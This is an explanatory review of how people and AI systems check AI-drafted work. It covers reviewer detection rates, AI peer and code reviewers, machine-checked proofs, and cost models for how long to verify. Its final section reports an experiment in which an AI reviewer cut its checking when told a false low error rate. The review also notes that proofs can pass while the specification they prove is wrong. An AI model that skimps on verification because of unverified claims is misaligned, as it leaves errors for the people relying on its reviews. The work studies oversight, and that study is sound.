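A checklist reminds the reviewer where to look and what should be there. Fagan's inspectors and the engineers whom Vallespir and Nichols studied all used checklists, so their detection rates don't show how many defects they would have found without one. The standard tables in the systematic reviews also worked like checklists but did not prevent omissions.

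Tests can reveal faults that a reviewer would miss, but only if someone wrote a test for them. In METR's study, maintainers rejected well over half of the AI patches that had passed an automated grader. Tufano and colleagues gave developers tests of each program's basic functions, and the typical developer working without AI still found only half of the planted issues. Every developer had the tests, so the study doesn't show how much the tests helped. Tests also offer less protection if the AI system that misread a request wrote them too, because they may check for the same wrong behavior.

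Linking each claim to its source should help reviewers recognise a wrong claim, because they can see the right answer beside it. The closest experimental evidence is on explanations of an AI's answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, these can make people rely on the AI more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. A link to the exact row of a table makes checking that easy, but a link to a 40-page report barely does, and the reviewer may take the presence of a citation as a reason not to open the report.

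Some tools help by showing reviewers what they would otherwise have to work out. In an experiment by Hanam and colleagues, cited by Tufano and colleagues, people reviewed code faster and found more bugs when they used a tool that traces which parts of a program a change could affect. Only 11 people took part, completing 22 reviews, so the result needs repeating. In an experiment by Khandelwal and colleagues with 183 students, adding game-like features to the review tool made no difference to the quality of the reviews.

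### Second readers

Another way to catch more defects is to add a reader. Two readers together find

share found together = first reader's share + second reader's share − share that both find

Suppose two reviewers each find half of the defects. If their misses are independent, they both find the same 25% of the defects, so together they find 50 + 50 − 25, or 75%. If they find exactly the same defects, the second reviewer adds nothing and the total stays at 50%. Their individual detection rates are the same in both cases, so a team has to compare which defects each one found to learn whether the second reviewer is worth having.

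Panko's spreadsheet experiment falls between these extremes. Students working alone missed 37% of the errors and groups of three missed 17%, about what 1.8 independent readers would miss (0.37^1.8 ≈ 0.17). The groups did worse than three independent readers would have, probably because some errors were hard for everyone, and members may also have persuaded each other to drop correct findings. In visual search, having two people work together did not raise detection of rare targets.

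The overlap between two readers' findings can also give a rough detection rate when nobody knows how many defects exist. If the second reader works independently, the first reader's findings are a sample of the defects, and the share that the second also finds estimates the second reader's detection rate.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, measured this overlap in the peer reviews of 82 papers submitted to *Nature* and its sister journals. They split each review into separate criticisms and used an AI model, which they tested against human judgements, to find pairs that made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. They found that 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another's review. This isn't directly comparable to a detection rate, because some criticisms are matters of opinion and editors often choose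 reviewers with different expertise so that they will notice different things, but it is close to the 25% to 33% of planted errors that BMJ's reviewers found.

### AI as the second reader

Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms in a human's review, almost the same share as a second human did. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and an estimated 82% of those were correct. On this evidence, one AI reviewer adds about as much to a human's review as another person would.

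Each additional AI reviewer adds less, because AI reviewers tend to repeat one another. If the three models' findings had been independent, together they would have raised about 61% of a human reviewer's criticisms (1 − 0.73³). They raised 46%, about as many as two independent reviewers would have. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people. These figures exaggerate the difference, because each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms and probably chose the most obvious ones, while people could make as many as they liked.

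Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 of the criticisms. They decided whether each was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Criticisms judged correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
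| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong about twice as often as the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more likely to be important. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of criticisms that met all three standards. The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI, since a person who lists every typo lowers their average. The researchers also told the models to support each criticism with quotations. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time, so judgements of importance were fairly subjective.

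The scientists judged only the criticisms reviewers made, not the problems they missed, so the table contains no detection rates. Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including a poor grasp of the methods that specialists in a field accept and overstatement of minor issues. They conclude that AI reviewers should complement people, not replace them.

### Developers who see an AI review first

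The human and AI reviewers in that comparison worked separately. In practice, a developer often sees the AI's comments before starting their own review, so their review may not be independent.

Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers complete 72 reviews of small Python and Java programs. The researchers had planted 48 issues, including bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The developers worked without help in a third of the reviews, started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) in another third, and started from a review that listed every planted issue in the rest. The researchers had written the complete reviews themselves but described them to the developers as automated.

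| | No AI review | ChatGPT review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Working alone, the developers found half of the planted issues. If they had also found half of the 58% that ChatGPT missed, the total would have been about 71%. They reached only 50%, so they added little to ChatGPT's reviews. The issues that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to find, which would explain part of the gap.

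The AI reviews also seem to have narrowed developers' search for defects. Those who started from an AI review commented mostly on the lines it had flagged. In total, developers with ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. Similarly, in OpenAI's experiment with CriticGPT, contractors deleted the AI's comments more often than they added their own.

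The extra issues that developers reported with ChatGPT's help were mostly minor. Two experienced developers rated the severity of these issues at 1.6 on a scale of 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. ChatGPT missed some serious issues, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

AI reviews did not save time either. Developers took about 14 minutes longer on average with ChatGPT's review, though times varied so much that this could be chance. Even the complete review did not make them faster, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. They kept nearly all of the complete review's comments, but all of those comments were correct, so the result doesn't show whether they would have caught a false one.

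The developers' confidence was also about the same in all three conditions, so it didn't indicate how many issues they had found. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own review before they see the AI's. This wouldn't save time, but it would keep the two reviews independent, which is what makes a second reader useful. GPT-4 is now old, and a current model would probably list more of the planted issues. That would raise the total found, but it might also give developers less reason to search for the rest.

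### AI reviewers in real projects

Records from working projects show whether AI reviewers speed up decisions, but they are less informative about defects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that pull requests took longer to close after a company introduced an AI reviewer, possibly because developers spent time fixing the issues it raised. Developers generally thought the tool improved their code, but the study found no conclusive saving in time or effort.

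*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, had more mixed results. It examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026, and grouped the projects by how they adopted AI reviewers. Some adopted them gradually, some moved quickly to early AI reviewers that only commented on the code, and some waited and then moved quickly to agents, which can also look up other files and run tools.

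Decisions on pull requests became faster in the gradual adopters and in the projects that moved quickly to agents. In the gradual adopters, the time from opening a pull request to deciding on it fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines. Decision time did not change significantly in projects that had rushed to adopt the early reviewers.

Dividing by the number of lines can make large changes look quick. A 100-line change that takes one day scores 10 days per thousand lines, while a 500-line change that takes two days scores 4. In the two groups that sped up, reviews involving agents more often covered large changes, so this measure may account for part of the speedup. But pull requests in those groups that an agent reviewed first, or that several agents reviewed, were also less likely to wait more than two days, which suggests that decisions were faster. All of these figures measure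 elapsed time, not time spent checking.

Reviews that involved AI were not consistently better than reviews by people alone. Zhong and colleagues had no count of escaped defects, so they looked for warning signs such as a very large change or a missing description. Most kinds of review that involved AI had more of these signs. The increase came mainly from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which an AI tool that reviews everything triggers automatically. Whether that is harmful depends on whether people still review the code independently.

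In many cases, human reviewers seem to have done little more than approve the change. When an agent commented first, it usually posted a summary and a person replied with a single short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged the change. The reviewer may have read the code closely but apparently could not confirm that the fix worked.

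### Proofs that a machine checks

Machine-checked proofs are the most complete form of automated review. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a mathematical statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the rules of logic and what the author has already proved or assumed. Unless the kernel has a bug, nobody needs to read the proof, however long it is and whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

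Someone still has to read the statement, because the kernel doesn't check whether it is the right thing to prove. Suppose an AI system writes a program to sort a list of numbers and proves that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement. If the reviewer adds that every number in the input must appear in the output, a program that turns 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3 would still pass, despite losing a 3. The statement also has to require that each number appear as many times in the output as in the input.

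In each version of this example, the defect is something missing from the statement. The reviewer also has to check the definitions and assumptions the statement relies on. If two assumptions contradict each other, the author can prove anything from them, and the kernel will accept the proof.

Machine checking can save a lot of time when the statement being proved is much shorter than its proof. A theorem may take a few lines to state and thousands to prove. For a business application, a complete statement of what the owner wants could be long and hard to get right. Rust's compiler doesn't need a statement of what the program is for because it guarantees something narrower, but it could not detect the step missing from Sumner's translation of Bun.

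## How much checking is worth its cost?

Few drafts come with a proof of correctness that a computer can check, so a person usually must decide how long to look for defects. Stopping early saves time but lets more defects through. The right stopping point depends on how long defects take to find and how much trouble a missed one causes.

### The break-even price

If an AI tool saves time and also reduces escaped defects, nobody has to weigh one against the other. The AI-assisted process in the six systematic reviews was of this kind, since it was faster and left slightly fewer errors. When a tool is faster but lets more defects through, Lijo calculates a break-even price:

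break-even price = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and leaves three extra defects in every 100 tasks. The break-even time is 18 ÷ 0.03, or 600 minutes per defect, so using the AI saves time overall only if a missed defect takes less than ten hours to deal with later. If a tool is slower but lets fewer defects through, the extra time is worthwhile only if a missed defect would take longer than the break-even time to deal with. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost.

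On the task that AI handled badly, the faster group of consultants with AI saved 11.5 minutes, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. They saved time overall only if each additional wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and undo. The slower group saved 6.8 minutes with 13.9 points more wrong answers, so their break-even point was about 49 minutes. Consultants without AI took 38 minutes to do the whole task, so either limit leaves enough time to redo the analysis but not to repair much of the damage from acting on a wrong recommendation.

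The same calculation can show whether a check is worthwhile. For the analysts' briefs described earlier, skipping the check saved 28 minutes but raised the share of briefs with a defect by 21 percentage points, so the check was worth doing if a wrong figure would take more than about 133 minutes to correct.

### When another minute of checking pays

A reviewer can choose any checking time, not just a full check or none. To find the best one, Lijo adapts a theory of search that Koopman set out in *Search and Screening* (1946), a report for the US Navy. The model uses five quantities:

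- q is the draft defect rate.
- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking.
- k is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect if there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect found in review.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs whoever has to deal with it later, and is larger than R.

If a draft contains a defect, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

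1 − exp(−V/k)

Here exp(−V/k) is the chance that the reviewer has not found the defect after V minutes. With k = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the defect in 5 minutes and an 86% chance in 10. Each extra minute raises the chance of finding it by less than the one before.

Finding a defect in review saves c − R minutes. At the start of the check, the chance of finding one is about q/k per minute, so each minute of checking saves about q × (c − R)/k minutes. Checking pays only if that saving is greater than the minute it takes, which means that q must be above

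threshold = k/(c − R)

Lijo's example uses k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600. The threshold is then 5/590, or 0.85%, and drafts with a lower defect rate are not worth checking.

Above the threshold, the reviewer should continue until the next minute would save only one minute. The saving shrinks in proportion to exp(−V/k) as the check goes on, so the best stopping time solves

q × (c − R)/k × exp(−V/k) = 1

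which gives

V = k × ln(q/threshold)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A draft defect rate of 10% is 11.8 times the threshold, so the best checking time is 5 × ln(11.8), or about 12 minutes.

| Draft defect rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Drafts with an escaped defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
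| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The last column shows that, as long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate AI system shortens the review but doesn't reduce the number of escaped defects. The reviewer always stops when the chance of an undiscovered defect has fallen to 0.85%, and a better draft starts closer to that point. Escaped defects become rarer only when the AI is accurate enough for the reviewer to skip checking altogether.

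The detection rate also falls as the AI improves, even though this imaginary reviewer is never careless. A low detection rate on very accurate drafts may therefore result from sensibly spending little time on them, as well as from the difficulty of spotting rare defects.

Making defects faster to find would help more. If links to sources cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, the best checking time for a 10% defect rate would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts with an escaped defect would halve to 0.42%.

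### The cost of over-trust

These checking times are best only if the reviewer knows the true defect rate. Suppose 10% of drafts are defective but the reviewer believes only 1% are. They will check each draft for less than a minute instead of 12. Including the repairs they no longer make, they save 12.3 minutes per draft. But the share of drafts with an escaped defect rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, which adds an average of 45.8 minutes per draft later. Trusting the drafts too much therefore wastes about 33 minutes per draft, although a study that timed only the reviewer would show a saving.

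Excessive suspicion wastes much less time than excessive trust. If the reviewer believed that every draft was defective, they would check for about 24 minutes and waste 7. Small mistakes in either direction hardly matter. For example, a reviewer who believes that the defect rate is half its true value wastes only 1.5 minutes.

Lijo proves that a reviewer who over-trusts the AI will never check for longer or let fewer defects through than one who knows the true rate. This holds however detection improves with checking time, although the exact losses depend on Lijo's detection formula.

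### How many audits before checking can stop?

A reviewer who wants to stop checking needs evidence that the defect rate is below the threshold, here 0.85%. If the true rate were exactly 0.85%, the chance of auditing n drafts and finding no defects would be (1 − 0.0085)ⁿ. This chance is below 5% at n = 352, so 352 clean audits in a row would give 95% confidence that the rate is below the threshold. Dividing 3 by the threshold gives roughly the number of clean audits needed. If a missed defect wasted only an hour, the threshold would be 10% and 29 clean audits would be enough.

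Even an AI system with a true defect rate of 0.5%, which is below the threshold, would pass this test by producing 352 clean drafts in a row only about 17% of the time. The audits also have to be more thorough than ordinary review. If auditors found half of the defects, 352 clean results would show only that the rate was below about 1.7%, twice the threshold.

The result applies only to the kind of task the auditors sampled. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of document work. One model was right on 93% of items overall but on only 32% of those that involved reconciling account balances. Someone who relied on its overall record would expect 7% of the reconciliation answers to be wrong, but 68% were.

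Reviewers may not need to check every item. When Ahuja had models cite sources and state their confidence, a reviewer could have skipped about half of the output. The remaining errors would have stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 configurations. But for summaries of real company filings, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong. Ahuja worked alone, used mostly synthetic documents and calculated the amount of review without observing any reviewers.

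### What a missed defect costs in software

The ten-hour figure in Lijo's example is an assumption. For software, *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) collected measurements from earlier studies. Removing a defect after release took a median of 27.6 working hours, compared with 1.95 hours when a code review had found it. Reviews found a median of 1.18 defects per working hour.

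On these figures, finding a defect in review saves about 25.7 hours, so an average hour of review saves about 30 hours. Reviewers find fewer defects in later hours, but more review would still save time overall until finding the next defect took about 26 hours.

That estimate assumes every missed defect would survive until release. Testing would catch many of them first, and removing a defect found in system testing took a median of 6.2 hours. If system testing caught all of them, an hour of review would save about five hours instead of 30.

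The data are old and leave out the harm to customers, which Wagner found to be among the hardest costs to measure. Removing a defect after release took anywhere from 3.9 to 250 hours. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) identifies the cost of removal after release and how detection changes with effort as two of the quantities most worth investigating.

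### Defects that more time won't reveal

Evidence on human review suggests that reviewers miss some defects however long they look, whereas in Lijo's model they can find any defect given enough time. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment missed about half of the faults even though they were not rushing.

Suppose a reviewer could never recognise 40% of the defects. With the same k, R and c, defects would escape in about 13% of drafts at a draft defect rate of 30%, and in about 5% at a rate of 10%. A better AI system would then reduce escaped defects after all, because it would make fewer of the mistakes the reviewer cannot recognise.

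The formula also treats review as an endless search in random places, sometimes the same one twice, whereas a person who reads from beginning to end eventually finishes. In *Human performance in sampling inspection* (1979), 60 students stopped searching at a point that closely matched a model of systematic search.

For a systematic reader, the main decision may be whether to read the draft at all. The analyst in the earlier example took 25 minutes to check a brief, found 70% of defects and spent 15 minutes repairing each one. If a missed defect wastes 600 minutes, this check saves time on average when more than 6.1% of drafts contain a defect. At a defect rate of 7%, the analyst should check, and about 2% of the finished briefs will contain a defect. If a slightly better AI system lowered the rate to 6%, the analyst should skip the check, and all of those defects would remain in the finished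 briefs. The better system would save time overall but nearly triple the number of defects in finished briefs.

Finding a defect may also take longer when defects are rare, which *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues can raise the cost of verifying very accurate work. If halving the defect rate from 10% to 5% doubled k to 10 minutes, the best checking time would fall only from 12.3 minutes to 10.8, and the share of drafts with an escaped defect would double to 1.7%.

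### Drafts with several defects

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one defect, but the AI scribe drafts in Biro's test averaged 2.9 errors. A reviewer who finds one error may therefore have reason to suspect more. According to *A Bayesian Optimal Foraging Model of Human Visual Search*, people miss many targets when they don't know how many there are, because it is hard to decide when to stop searching.

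*Extension of the visual search models of inspection* calculates the best time to stop searching for several defects scattered at random. Defects in AI drafts may cluster instead, for example when one misread instruction affects a whole page.

Lijo tested what happens if the reviewer stops at the first defect they find. Defects then escape in 0.60% of drafts when the draft defect rate is 30%, 0.77% when it is 10% and 0.84% when it is 2%. Slightly more defects therefore escape when the AI is more accurate.

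### Do people check this way?

Lijo's formula implies that people should check for longer when defects are common, costly or slow to find. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. The students stopped after one or two complete scans, the best policy in the researchers' model. But when they were looking for a single fault, only the type of fault affected how long they searched. Contrary to Lijo's formula, the defect rate and costs had no effect.

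People seem to respond to costs when they decide what to reject. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, ten people accepted or rejected simulated computer chips. A model in which they weighed costs and benefits fitted their choices best, but only when it also assumed that they adjusted too little when conditions changed.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check AI responses, though their actual behavior may differ.

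Information about particular answers can also direct checking toward the wrong ones. In one condition of *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain the AI's whole answer was reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. The researchers found no significant difference between these rates when people saw no display of uncertainty.

Reviewers may check more if they see the AI's mistakes than if they are told its average defect rate. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) cites research in which people who had experienced an automated system's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Reviewers who learn from experience can still underestimate the defect rate, because they see only the defects they find. If they respond by checking less, they will find even fewer defects and trust the AI more.

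### When someone else pays for the defect

Lijo's best checking time is based on all the time lost to a missed defect, whoever loses it. A worker may count only their own share. If they would lose 60 of the 600 minutes, their personal threshold would be 5/50, or 10%, and they would have no reason to check drafts with a 10% defect rate. Each unchecked draft would lead to an average of 60 minutes of lost time later, mostly other people's. Checking for 12 minutes would have reduced the total time, including the check, to about 18 minutes.

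Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this conflict in a similar model, where workers also choose whether to use AI at all. Small differences in how well workers can check may move them abruptly from checking AI work to passing it on unchecked. More accurate AI can also worsen an employer's results, because it gives some workers reason to delegate more and check less. Training these workers to trust AI less would not solve the problem, because they are neither lazy nor mistaken about it. Making them bear more of the consequences of errors might help, although Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives can also backfire.

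Lijo's model also leaves out the option of throwing a draft away. Kuhle's *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes that option in a model of people deciding which research papers to read. Readers in the model trust the most reliable authors, ignore the least reliable and check those in between.

Suppose that a perfect check of an AI draft takes 12 minutes, using a sound draft saves 60 minutes, and using a defective one loses 600. Checking is then worthwhile only if between 2% and 80% of drafts are defective. Below 2%, the expected loss from using a draft unchecked is less than the 12 minutes a check takes. Above 80%, so few drafts are sound that checking them takes more time than it saves, and it is better to leave them unopened.

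In Kuhle's model, this range narrows from both ends as writing gets easier, because more papers compete for the same reading time. It widens again only if checking gets easier faster than writing does. Kuhle doesn't measure how people's checking has changed, but the prediction is consistent with what happened at the company that doubled its pull requests and left more of them without human review.

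### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of his model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

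When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, its checking increased abruptly as the rate rose, whereas his formula predicts a gradual increase. In 96% of these 120 reviews, it looked up either every figure or none. It switched from none to all between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the break-even point in its instructions. A full check caught every planted error and left none to find, so the reviews did not show the constant rate of escaped defects that Lijo's formula predicts.

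The prediction about over-trust held up better. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when given the true rate, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs instead of none. By the time values in its instructions, it saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes to be lost later. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not restore the checking.

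The study is a single author's preprint, written with AI help. It tested only one reviewer model, which was given the costs in its instructions. It included no human reviewers, so it cannot show how people respond to a stated error rate.

Lijo also had to plant the errors, because Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI model that wrote the drafts, made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the AI that did the work and make the same mistakes. A test with planted errors cannot reveal this problem.
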